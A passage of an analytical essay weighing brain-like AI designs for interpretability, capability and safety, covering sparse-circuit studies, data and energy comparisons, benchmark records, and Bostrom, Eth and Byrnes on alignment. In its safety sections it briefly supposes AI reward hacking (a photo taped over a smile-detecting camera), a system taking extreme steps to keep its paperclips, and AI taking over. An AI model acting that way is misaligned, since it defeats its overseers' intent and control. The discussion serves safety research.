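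Another circuit predicts whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages them over the text so far, and predicts two if the average is high enough. The researchers realised that this method should fail on long lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. When they tried longer lists, the complete model made this mistake. They could also make it predict two brackets when only one was needed by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list.

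This is a good result on the prediction check because the explanation predicted errors nobody had seen. The trick with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability. That suggests the dense models may use a similar method, and that studying a sparse model can reveal something about an ordinary one.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. This is a harder test, since one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The researchers tested OpenAI's coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. In the sparse models, the zero weights need no explanation, and people could explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time. They could not do this for the dense models.

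Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Some of this inefficiency comes from their training method, which they expect to improve. But much of it comes from graphics chips, which are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. The researchers think that even specialised hardware could not make this kind of sparse model as efficient as a dense one, because the hardware would need extra space for the wiring that takes each weight to the right place.

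### The Dragon Hatchling

The Dragon Hatchling, a language model that the company Pathway introduced in 2025, has sparse, non-negative activations and units that interact locally. Its working memory consists of connections that grow stronger when the units they link are active together. Pathway reports that particular connections strengthen whenever the model processes a particular concept, and that the model performs about as well as GPT-2 at sizes from 10 million to a billion weights.

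If each of these connections has a single meaning, an investigator could see what the model is holding in working memory by listing the strongest ones. That would be valuable because an ordinary transformer's working memory is a large store of unlabeled activations. But these are the developer's own results, and a connection that strengthens when the text mentions money might also strengthen for other reasons. Outsiders would need to check a random sample of connections, including ones that don't make good examples. They would also need to weaken a connection and test whether the model loses track of the associated concept and nothing else.

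The design also doesn't fully solve the problem of explanations going out of date. A connection's strength may change from one sentence to the next while its meaning stays the same, and then an explanation of it would last. But if what the model learns in use can also change the meaning, investigators would have to keep checking that the explanation still holds.

### Does hardware decide how readable AI becomes?

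Gao and colleagues had to build readable models on hardware poorly suited to such models. Seet and colleagues argue that the problem is general and that electronic hardware leads developers towards models that nobody can read.

They start from the older models that people find easiest to interpret. A decision tree considers one feature at a time. An additive model gives each feature its own function and adds up the results:

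$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

An analyst can plot each feature's function separately and see how that feature affects the answer. This is much harder when features interact. With 20 features, there are 190 possible pairs, 1,140 groups of three and just over a million combinations of all sizes. Seet and colleagues call a model "localised" if it includes interactions only when they substantially improve its predictions.

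Graphics chips make this restriction easy to ignore because they can exchange huge amounts of data with very little delay. Developers can connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and let training set the weights. If communication were slow and resource-intensive, as it is between neurons, developers would have to keep most of the work local, and each part would need to do more by itself.

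Seet and colleagues argue by analogy and report no experiments. The OpenAI results support part of their argument by showing that readable wiring is very inefficient on current chips. But the sparse models were still trained on ordinary chips, so electronic hardware doesn't rule out readable wiring. The claim that more capable local parts would themselves be readable is harder to accept, because moving complexity from the connections into the parts could leave just as much to explain. A system built from parts as complicated as real neurons might have a simple wiring diagram and still be very hard to understand.

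It is also not an argument for today's brain-like chips. Seet and colleagues think that analogue electronics would give developers little reason to build models that are more local than today's, and that electrical noise would make such devices harder to interpret. They compare six kinds of hardware and rate only one highly for both energy efficiency and what each part can compute. That one uses molecules that change shape, and nobody can yet manufacture it in practical form.

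### Larger models, whole systems and the brain itself

The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from small models. Most of OpenAI's experiments used eight-layer transformers that could read only 256 tokens at a time. When the researchers made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and easier to interpret. But they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Longer training also improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger. So a larger model can keep the benefit of sparse wiring, but these experiments don't show that a general-purpose system would.

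Gao and colleagues don't expect to build a leading model this way. One alternative is to train a small sparse model alongside a dense one and translate between their activations at each layer. In a preliminary test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark instead of a double one. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest using the same approach to study only the behaviour that matters most for safety, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining an entire model.

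Another objection is that readable units don't make a readable system. The OpenAI researchers answered this for a few narrow behaviours, by following whole circuits from input to output and using them to predict mistakes, but not for a complete model. They explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. At that speed, 10,000 behaviours would take one person about 40 working years, and harder behaviours would probably take longer. Even the bracket circuit left out components with 1,217 further connections. Some parts also had a clear meaning within a task but not across all the training data.

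Automated tools could speed this up, but only if the behaviour has a reasonably short explanation. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and von Neumann suspected something similar about vision. Sparse wiring can remove complexity that comes from tangled connections, but not complexity inherent in the task.

The brain seems to be a counterexample, since scientists still understand it poorly despite its sparse wiring, non-negative firing and tight energy budget. Part of the reason is that they have poor access to it. Another, Seet and colleagues suggest, is that neurons compute functions that don't match the ones people use in mathematics. The brain also changes constantly and sends chemical signals outside its wiring. Any of these factors could hide the benefit of sparse wiring and the other constraints.

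Neuroscience has also had some successes. Whittington and Dorrell note that recordings from single dopamine neurons helped show that the brain learns from errors in its predictions of reward, and that grid cells gave researchers important clues about how animals track their location. A fair test of the constraints would compare the same system with and without them. Nobody can do this with a human brain, but Whittington and colleagues and Gao and colleagues have done it with artificial networks, and in both cases the constrained networks were easier to interpret. The difficulty of understanding the brain therefore doesn't outweigh their results, though it is a good reason to doubt that wiring constraints alone would make a system understandable.

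## Whether general capability requires copying the brain

Feedback loops, lifelong learning and analogue hardware can each make a system harder to explain. A developer could still justify using them if no other kind of design could reach general intelligence. People who want to model AI on the brain usually argue that the brain is the only general intelligence anyone has seen, that it learns from very little data, and that it uses very little power.

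### The only working example

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, assume that there are a vast number of possible designs and that very few would have human-level intelligence. An engineer who searched them blindly would probably fail, so it makes sense to look at designs similar to the human brain, which they call "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible". They also use the brain to decide which existing methods deserve more effort. If an algorithm performs poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, more engineering would probably improve its performance.

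Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, add that evolution has been improving the circuits animals use to act in the world for more than 500 million years. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick" that works only because much older skills of sensing and moving support it. On this view, once a machine had the abilities of a mouse, fairly little work would remain to give it those of a human.

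AI has since progressed in a different order. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a 2026 paper by Zador, Fellous and colleagues, acknowledges that language models now solve open problems in mathematics, although AI still can't clear a dinner table and wash the dishes. Evidently, machines could do abstract work without first having a mouse's skills.

The usual reply to the existence proof is that general intelligence may not require the brain's design. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but airliners don't flap their wings. The brain proves that at least one design for general intelligence works, but it doesn't show how many others would. Hassabis and colleagues therefore also need their assumption that working designs are rare, and every capable system that borrows little from the brain makes that assumption less likely.

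Engineers can accept the aircraft analogy and still learn from biology. The Wright brothers got the idea of twisting an aircraft's wings to control it partly from watching birds. They could also measure lift in a wind tunnel, which helped them identify the useful features of a wing. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for intelligence, so it is harder to know which features of the brain are worth copying. Hassabis and colleagues would probably accept selective copying, since they call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement" and care more about the brain's algorithms than its physical mechanisms.

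The proof also applies only to the complete set of features that makes the brain intelligent. Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that brain-like algorithms, as he defines them, can do everything people can do, so they can certainly reach AGI. A design that copies only spikes or only feedback loops is not guaranteed to reach it.

### How much a child hears

According to Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, or at most roughly 30 to 40 million by age three. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, put the total by age 13 at under 100 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of about 350 million by college age. DeepSeek (2026)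 trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens.

| Person | Words heard or read | Tokens V4-Pro trained on for each of those words |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year-old | At most about 40 million | At least 825,000 |
| 13-year-old | Under 100 million | More than 330,000 |
| College student | About 350 million | About 94,000 |

A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so these ratios are somewhat too high, but the gap is still enormous. It has also grown since Warstadt and colleagues described typical models as needing 1,000 to 10,000 times as much language as a child.

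The comparison is unfair to the model in one respect, because V4-Pro learned far more than a 13-year-old knows, including several programming languages. Some of the gap also exists because developers have had little reason to train on less text. Warstadt and colleagues ran a competition in which teams trained models on no more than 100 million words. On its tests of grammar and language understanding, the winners beat Llama 2, which had trained on trillions of words. They used an improved transformer and didn't need a brain-like design. Many other teams imitated childhood by moving from easy material to hard, but this mostly failed. The tests covered much less than people now expect from a language model, so the result only narrows the gap.

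A further objection is that children don't start from nothing. Zador and colleagues describe the genome as a compact set of rules for building a brain, produced by countless "training" trials during evolution. If those trials count as data, children no longer seem to learn from so little. But the human genome has only about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to hold what an adult knows. Evolution could pass on only a way of learning, some rough wiring and a set of drives, and a brain-like design would copy these. Byrnes goes further and rejects the idea of "evolutionary pretraining" because he thinks the cortex starts with no useful knowledge. If he is right, children's efficiency must come largely from how the brain learns, which strengthens the case for copying it.

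Children also learn from what they see, touch and do. Zador and colleagues note that by the time a child learns the word "heavy", she has spent months picking things up. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* warns that comparing a model's training tokens with the words a child hears may therefore be misleading. *Baby Scale* (2026) offers some support. It trained language models on transcripts of what individual children heard, and extra data helped reasonably well with grammar but less with meaning and knowledge of the world. Perhaps the words a child hears are enough to teach grammar, while much of the rest comes through the senses. No single sense seems essential, since children born blind still learn to talk.

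Frank looked for a difference in the learning itself. In his model, the odds that a child of age $t$ says a particular word follow

$$\frac{P}{1-P} \propto t^{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ measures how quickly learning speeds up. If $\kappa$ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. He got values between 10.6 and 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling the child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,550. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

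Small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had values of about 1, so giving them a child's data didn't make them learn like a child. Frank suggests that children's learning accelerates because their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and because they use the language they already know to learn more. His evidence is a statistical fit and doesn't establish either cause. Parents' reports also partly measure how well a child can speak, which improves at the same ages. Larger language models can pick up a new word from a prompt, but Frank notes that this ability typically appears only after training on far more data than a child receives.

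Data efficiency would matter more if developers ran short of text. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, training datasets for language models grow 3.7-fold each year, and the largest public collections of text are only about ten times larger than the largest training sets. At that rate, training sets would match those collections in about 21 months. Developers can stretch the supply by repeating text or generating more, but the prospect of a shortage still gives them a reason to want a system that learns from less data, whether or not it resembles a brain.

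### What the brain does with 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a frontier language model takes on the order of 50 gigawatt-hours, roughly fifty times the figure that Zador and colleagues gave for GPT-3 in 2023. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because watts measure a rate and watt-hours a total. Over 18 years, a brain uses

$$20 \text{ W} \times 158{,}000 \text{ hours} \approx 3.2 \text{ megawatt-hours}$$

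so one training run takes about as much energy as 16,000 brains use while growing up.

But every person has to grow a brain, whereas developers can train a model once and copy it. If 100 million people use the model, the energy used to train it comes to half a kilowatt-hour per person, which a brain uses in 25 hours.

Running a trained model takes energy separate from the energy used to train it, and the fair comparison is between the total energy a machine and a brain use to do the same job. Suppose a machine draws 1,000 watts and writes a report in one minute. It uses about 17 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 50 minutes. If a person would need two hours to write the report, the machine uses less energy than the person's brain, even though it draws fifty times as much power. A slower machine or an easier task could reverse the result.

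Much of the remaining difference comes from hardware. Ordinary computers keep memory and processing separate, and moving data between them takes far more energy than the arithmetic does. In the brain, the same synapses and neurons do both jobs. Zador and colleagues want chips that work more like this, and hope eventually to match today's large computing clusters with a machine that draws less than a kilowatt. Transformers could benefit from such chips too.

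The brain also saves energy by keeping most of its neurons silent at any moment. Engineers already use a similar approach in AI models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro divides parts of its network into "experts" and sends each token to a few of them, so it uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, about 3%, for each token.

The energy argument is therefore mainly about cost. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on 20 watts, but a machine that needed a thousand times as much power could still do the same work. The argument would apply to capability only if developers couldn't get enough electricity to keep improving their systems. Even then, they might do better to try efficient digital chips first, because a device that stores what it has learned only in its own analogue parts would be the hardest kind to inspect.

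### What the Bitter Lesson rejects

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay that both sides of this debate often cite, reviews 70 years of AI research. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, concludes that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin.

His first example is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers gave up hand-designed features for networks that learned their own. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off, and a method based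 on search or learning overtook the hand-built approach.

Sutton objects to "building in how we think we think". He thinks the contents of minds, such as our ideas about space, objects and symmetry, are too complex to describe simply, and von Neumann suspected the same of visual analogy. Sutton argues that programmers should build in only the "meta-methods" that let a system find such contents itself, and he names search and learning as the two that seem to scale without limit.

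According to Asterisk, by about 2020 many AI researchers had accepted that simple methods with enough computation beat hand-crafted details, including ones from the brain. Opponents of brain-like AI can cite this because many brain-inspired features are human ideas about how thinking works. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model fits this account, since replacing its brain-inspired hierarchy with an ordinary transformer hardly changed its score.

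Supporters can reply that the cortex's way of learning may be a meta-method. Sutton writes that he wants "AI agents that can discover like we can", and copying how people learn is different from copying what they know. He also lists convolution among the few ideas that modern vision systems kept, and convolution came partly from studies of the visual cortex. The essay therefore leaves open whether to copy the brain, but it suggests testing each feature by checking whether a system with it still outperforms one without it when both get much more data and computation.

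### Whether human intelligence is general

Some of the evidence for brain-like AI also raises doubts about using the brain as the standard for general capability. Zador and colleagues stress that brains evolved together with bodies. A fly's visual system suits the way it flies, and an owl's hearing depends on the shape of its head. Human brains are specialised too. People easily recognise a friend's face but struggle to multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads.

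Evolution also left accidents that no engineer would choose. In the human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in that layer, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's eye has no blind spot because its fibres run behind the cells. Human brains also have to be small enough at birth to fit through the mother's pelvis, a limit that doesn't apply to data centres. A faithful copy of the brain might include many such limits without being any more intelligent.

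Byrnes gives a good reason not to overstate how specialised human intelligence is. Over thousands of years, people invented language and science and built a $100 trillion economy without help from a more intelligent species. Human senses and drives may be specialised, but the ability to learn must be very general to have produced all that. Feather and colleagues hold the moderate view that the brain isn't necessarily the upper limit of intelligence but is still the only example of it that everyone accepts.

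The usual definition of AGI therefore partly measures how closely a machine resembles people. A machine could be better than any person at most intellectual work and still not meet the definition because it lacked one human skill. The definition is useful for asking which jobs a machine could take over, but it is a poor guide to when a machine becomes powerful enough to need careful control, which could happen long before it meets the definition.

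### The record to late 2026

If general capability required a brain-like design, systems that barely resemble the brain should have stalled on unfamiliar problems and long tasks. In *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025) reported that language models did poorly on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which they took as a sign of such stalling. They proposed adding three things they consider important in the brain: separate networks for choosing actions, knowledge organised into parts and wholes, and a memory for particular events.

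Scores on a newer test have since risen quickly. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize, the best AI score was about 0.5% at release and 30.2% in July, achieved by Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context. The second result suggests that managing text better outside the network can substitute for at least some of the memory that Rao and colleagues wanted to build into it.

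Models can also now do much longer tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives estimates of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). In May 2026, METR estimated 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as long as its tasks could reliably measure. A 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, and METR mostly uses software tasks with a clear test of success.

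These results don't prove that brain-like features are unnecessary, because the companies behind the leading closed models don't disclose their full architectures. Astra, which has the best score on ARC-AGI-3, reportedly loops its internal state, a feature it would share with the brain. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether looping improved the score, because they can't compare Astra with a version that lacks it.

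DeepSeek's V4-Pro is better evidence because the company has published its design. The model keeps the transformer, with changes that mainly reduce the computation needed to process long texts and make training more stable. DeepSeek itself estimates that the model trailed the leading models in its comparison, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by about three to six months on reasoning. Both of those models came before Astra. Still, a design with no spikes, no looped layers and no lasting learning during use got close to the best systems of early 2026. That counts heavily against the assumption that nearly all capable designs closely resemble the brain, but it doesn't show that such a design can reach AGI.

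### What language models still lack

Critics of language models have changed some of their claims as the models have improved. In 2023, Zador and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, wrote that language models struggled with many basic aspects of causal reasoning and physical common sense. By October 2026, Zador and colleagues called the leading models "impressively robust" within language. Their remaining criticisms concern the physical world, learning after release, and the use of energy and data.

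The gap in physical skill has narrowed in places. Robots that learned to walk in simulation can now cross natural terrain, and learned controllers race drones at the level of human champions. But Zador and colleagues say no existing system can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen, separate an egg and make an omelette. This limitation matters a great deal for robotics, but less for a definition of AGI that covers only intellectual work.

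LeCun still held this view in September 2026, when the French outlet Alliancy quoted him as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Byrnes also thinks they won't reach it. His main example is founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. He wrote in January 2026 that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this. He also argues that they couldn't invent language without first training on it, because their abilities come mostly from imitating people.

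METR's results cast doubt on the first claim but don't refute it. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would need seven more doublings to reach even one year. Running a company also differs from a long software task because the goals change and the results of a decision may take months to appear. Byrnes's claim about language is much harder to test. Researchers would have to train a capable system with no language in its data, which would remove most of what makes a language model work.

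The main disagreement is over whether a system has to keep learning. According to Asterisk, many AI researchers think a large enough language model might already store so much knowledge that it needn't learn anything permanently after training. Zador and colleagues regard saved documents and longer context windows as workarounds that "simulate memory without implementing learning". DeepSeek's V4 models can take in a million tokens at once, but the company still lists online learning, in which a model updates itself as new data arrive, as something for the future.

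Of the brain-like features, weights that keep changing have the strongest remaining case for being necessary for intellectual work. They would also do the most to make explanations of a model go out of date. Researchers could test whether they are necessary by giving the same months-long job to two copies of a model, one with frozen weights and a file of notes and the other with weights that keep changing. If the copy with notes did as well, developers could get the capability from a network that stays the same while people study it.

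## Whether a brain-like mind would be safer

Parents can't read a babysitter's neurons, but they may still trust her because they know roughly what people want and how people behave. If a brain-like AI had human motives, people might trust it for similar reasons, and it would matter less that its workings were hard to understand. Whether copying the brain would copy those motives depends on which parts the builders leave out.

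### Bostrom's ranking

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained why he thought neuromorphic AI was the least safe of the three routes. One reason was that copying can replace understanding, as in his exam comparison. In The Conversation, he said he wanted developers to be able to prove theorems about how a system would behave as it became superintelligent. That would be difficult with a system assembled from borrowed parts.

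Emulation also relies on copying, but a sufficiently accurate copy of a kind person should be kind. Neuromorphic AI would copy some of the brain's machinery for thinking and wouldn't have human motives by default. Its builders might therefore understand it as poorly as they would an emulation, without having human motives as the main safeguard. Bostrom was comparing typical designs, and he accepted that some neuromorphic systems would be safer than some systems designed from scratch.

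He also warned that trying to emulate a brain could produce neuromorphic AI first. Researchers would collect huge amounts of data on the brain's anatomy and improve their models of cortical circuits. AI developers could borrow from this work long before anyone managed to emulate a person.

Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% if emulation comes first, 20% if AI designed from scratch does, and 40% if neuromorphic AI does. If an emulation project has a probability $p$ of reaching its goal and otherwise produces neuromorphic AI, the risk is

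$$0.1p + 0.4(1 - p) = 0.4 - 0.3p$$

This is below 20% only if $p$ is more than two-thirds. So a project with even odds of success would make the world less safe, even though its goal is the safest of the three.

Building emulations first might not end the danger. Bostrom expected AI designed from scratch to become more powerful than emulations eventually, so someone would probably build it later. If each step carried a 10% risk, the total risk would be $1 - 0.9 \times 0.9$, or 19%, even if the emulation project was certain to succeed. Bostrom thought emulations would probably make the second step less dangerous, but he found it very unclear whether building emulations or designed AI first carried less risk overall.

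### Eth's J-curve

Eth agreed that neuromorphic AI was the worst option and explained why with a graph of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. One line slopes down because a more brain-like system tends to be messier and harder to align with the values its developers choose. A second curve slopes up because an especially close copy of the brain also copies human values. Their sum is roughly J-shaped, with safety falling to its lowest point at neuromorphic AI and then rising to its highest at emulation.

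Eth drew these curves without equations. Here is one formula with the right shape, in which $x$ runs from 0 (nothing like a brain) to 1 (an emulation):

$$S(x) = (1 - 0.8x) + x^4$$

The first part is the ease of alignment and the second is the benefit of inherited values. The numbers are arbitrary, but changing them shows which assumptions produce the dip:

| Assumption | Formula | From scratch | Lowest point | Emulation |
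|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth's shape | $1 - 0.8x + x^4$ | 1.00 | 0.65, at $x = 0.58$ | 1.20 |
| Human values arrive in proportion to similarity | $1 - 0.8x + x$ | 1.00 | No dip | 1.20 |
| AI designed from scratch is nearly as messy as a brain | $0.4 - 0.2x + x^4$ | 0.40 | 0.34, at $x = 0.37$ | 1.20 |
| Human values add half as much safety | $1 - 0.8x + 0.5x^4$ | 1.00 | 0.56, at $x = 0.74$ | 0.70 |

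The dip exists only if a design becomes messy before it is brain-like enough to have human values. That is plausible for emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, notes that a copy might need to be more accurate to inherit human values than to do useful work. But if values come mainly from a small part of the brain, as Byrnes thinks, a designer could copy that part and leave out most of the rest. The safety of a neuromorphic system would then depend on which features it copied, so a single measure of its similarity to the brain would not be enough to predict it.

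If human values are worth less than Eth assumed, emulation ranks below AI designed from scratch. Bostrom pointed out that people can be selfish and cruel, and that nobody knows how a good person would behave with superhuman abilities and a chance to take over the world.

Eth was more optimistic and argued for trying to develop emulation first. Psychologists could screen an emulated person for antisocial tendencies, and brains tolerate small errors. The first emulations would also be no cleverer than people, and none of the billions of people alive has taken over the world. Emulations might think much faster than people, though, which would give them time to design later AI carefully. He acknowledged that economic competition could lead firms to choose emulations for their profitability instead of their ethics. He also wanted to speed up emulation only in ways that favoured it over neuromorphic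 AI.

### Whether anyone designs AI from scratch

The third row of the table matters most for today's systems. Eth and Bostrom both assumed that programmers starting from scratch would produce something tidier than a brain. In 2016 this was still a reasonable guess. Slate Star Codex's *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (2016) described one view that neural networks would only recognise things, while an AI's desires would come from a new architecture more like normal programming. It also described a biologist's view that the whole brain runs on similar cells, so a method that explains one part is a big clue to the others.

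The biologist's view has held up better. Language models now plan, write code and carry out long tasks using networks that programmers trained but didn't write. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says people don't fully understand AI because it is "more grown than made". Researchers already disagreed in 2017 about how to classify such networks. Eth treated machine learning as a route to AI designed from scratch, while *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (Jilk, Herd and colleagues, 2017) described the deep learning methods used at DeepMind as neuromorphic.

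Bostrom's objection to neuromorphic AI applies to large trained networks too, so the downward line in Eth's graph should start much lower and be flatter, which nearly removes the dip. Language models also learn a great deal about human values from text without copying the brain, which Eth's graph doesn't account for. A model can know what people value without caring about it, so it is uncertain how much safety this knowledge adds. Still, Bostrom's ranking is now a weak reason to prefer a transformer to a brain-like design.

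### Human psychology as a guide

Safety researchers often warn against imagining an AI as a person. *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor*, a LessWrong post, says that using people as a reference point risks taking the comparison too far. Jilk and colleagues argued that neuromorphic AGI is an exception because its builders would reverse-engineer the essential computations of human thought, so human psychology should help to predict what it does.

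They also argued that social drives could make such a system safer. A child who wants company spends a lot of time with people and learns language and much else from them. If an AI needed similar drives to develop its abilities, its builders would have a practical reason to include them, and they could also make the AI friendlier. This challenges Bostrom's claim that neuromorphic AI would lack human motives, because human-like thought might require some of those motives.

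An unofficial, apparently machine-written summary of the paper on Hugging Face lists two further arguments. The first is that the real world is too unpredictable for anyone to fully verify any AGI, so being hard to verify isn't a special weakness of neuromorphic designs. The second is that human drives weaken once they are satisfied, and an AI's could too. For example, a reward of $n/(n + 10)$ for making $n$ paperclips reaches 0.5 after ten paperclips, and all the paperclips in the universe could add only another 0.5. A system with this reward would gain little from converting the planet into paperclips, though it might still take extreme steps to stop anyone from removing the ones it had.

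Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, criticises what he calls "unconditional" anthropomorphism, the assumption that every sufficiently capable AI will resemble an animal. Evolution made animals struggle to survive and reproduce, and AI systems have no such history. He accepts that AI could be like us but denies that it has to be. This fits with Jilk and colleagues' argument, which applies only to designs that copy the relevant parts of human psychology. A system with human-like memory but no human-like drives might have completely different goals from ours.

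The prediction check can therefore test whether psychology is a good guide to a particular system. Psychologists could forecast how the system will respond to praise, isolation or an opportunity to cheat, and investigators could compare their forecasts with those of a simple statistical model. Good forecasts would make the system less opaque even if nobody could explain its circuits. But the system would need to stay within the range of human experience, because nobody has studied people who can copy themselves or think a thousand times faster than others.

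One of the paper's four co-authors has since written, in an online comment, that he no longer considers this approach adequate. His first reason is that a neuromorphic AGI probably wouldn't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer, and he mentions Byrnes's long and lonely attempt to do so. His second is that people behave well partly because of the societies they live in, and an AGI wouldn't be in the same position. He thinks atrocities such as genocide and slavery depend not only on psychopaths or false beliefs but also on ordinary people with normal social instincts, who go along with their peers because they fear for their families. An AGI with the same instincts might do the same, or might face none of the social pressures that usually keep people in check.

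David Jilk, the paper's lead author, moved in the opposite direction. His *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* calls for AGI that is neuromorphic throughout and raised by people like a child in a caring environment. He thinks no fixed formula for reward could capture human interests. Upbringing might well help, but it doesn't remove his former co-author's first objection. Children respond to care because they are born with instincts that make it matter to them, and somebody would have to build those instincts into the machine.

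### Writing a reward for concern

Byrnes has worked for years on how to use brain-like AGI safely, and *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the collected edition of his posts, still calls this an open technical problem in its 2026 revision. A central part of the problem is the reward function, the code that scores how well things are going. The system learns to do more of whatever raises its score, so programmers need to write a reward function that leads it to care about people.

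Obvious choices of reward fail. If the system gets one point whenever its camera detects a smile, for example, taping a photograph of a smiling person over the lens would earn as many points as making somebody happy, and would be far easier. The programmers want to reward the system for believing that someone is better off, but they can't refer to that idea in code, just as Byrnes's programmer couldn't refer to curing Alzheimer's disease.

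The brain must have solved a version of this problem. In Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of a researcher who makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires and feels ashamed. The shame comes largely from innate circuits, which have no concept of a scientist. Byrnes's proposed explanation is that the brain contains many "Thought Assessors". Each learns to predict one signal from the innate circuits, such as the signal to laugh or flee, from whatever the rest of the brain is thinking. A simple version would work like this:

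$$\hat{s} = \sum_j w_j c_j, \qquad w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\,(s - \hat{s})\,c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the activity of learned concept $j$, $\hat{s}$ is the prediction, $s$ is the innate signal that follows, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose a baby laughs whenever her father tickles her, and only one concept, the tickling game, is active. If $\eta$ is 0.2, the prediction rises to 0.67 after five games and 0.89 after ten. Soon the thought of the game is enough to produce a strong prediction of laughter. The innate circuits can respond to that prediction even though they contain no concept of a game.

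Thought Assessors could also help investigators. The system's builders would know which signal each assessor predicts, so the assessors would have labels, unlike the system's concepts. It would be a useful warning if the assessor for fleeing became active during a conversation about an audit. Byrnes thinks the brain could have hundreds or thousands of assessors, which is a manageable number compared with millions of concepts. Investigators could use them to see how the system reacted to a thought, but not what the thought was.

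Marblestone thinks AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have neglected the signals that tell a system what to learn. He describes several findings that fit Byrnes's theory:

- A 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate share of its cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes places most of the innate circuits.
- In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird. The response weakens when the bird sings to a mate. Its reward therefore depends on a learned memory and on the social situation.
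- Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send separate teaching signals to different compartments of a learning centre.

These findings are good evidence that innate teaching signals are varied and complicated. They are much weaker evidence for Thought Assessors, which nobody has confirmed in detail, and they don't show that copying the signals would make a machine care about people. Bostrom raised a related worry in *Superintelligence* that an approximate copy of how people acquire values might work in familiar situations but generalise differently from a human in new ones.

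Marblestone suggests comparing the innate circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He expects this to need very large brain-mapping projects and to take more than a few years. He concedes that Byrnes's theory won't contribute much to safety if language models reach general intelligence without a brain-like architecture. He also concedes that even a perfect account of how the brain steers itself might not work for a superintelligence.

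### Seven proposals from neuroscience

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Marblestone, evaluate seven proposals, one of which is to study reward signals. They prefer methods that improve safety without making AI much more capable, and they aim for four benefits: robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting a system to do what people intend), assurance (being able to check that it does) and simulation (reproducing a human mind along with whatever makes it safe).

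| Proposal | What researchers would do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory digital twins | Train networks to predict the responses of sensory neurons, then find out how they work | Robustness |
| Embodied digital twins | Simulate an animal's brain and body in a virtual world | Simulation |
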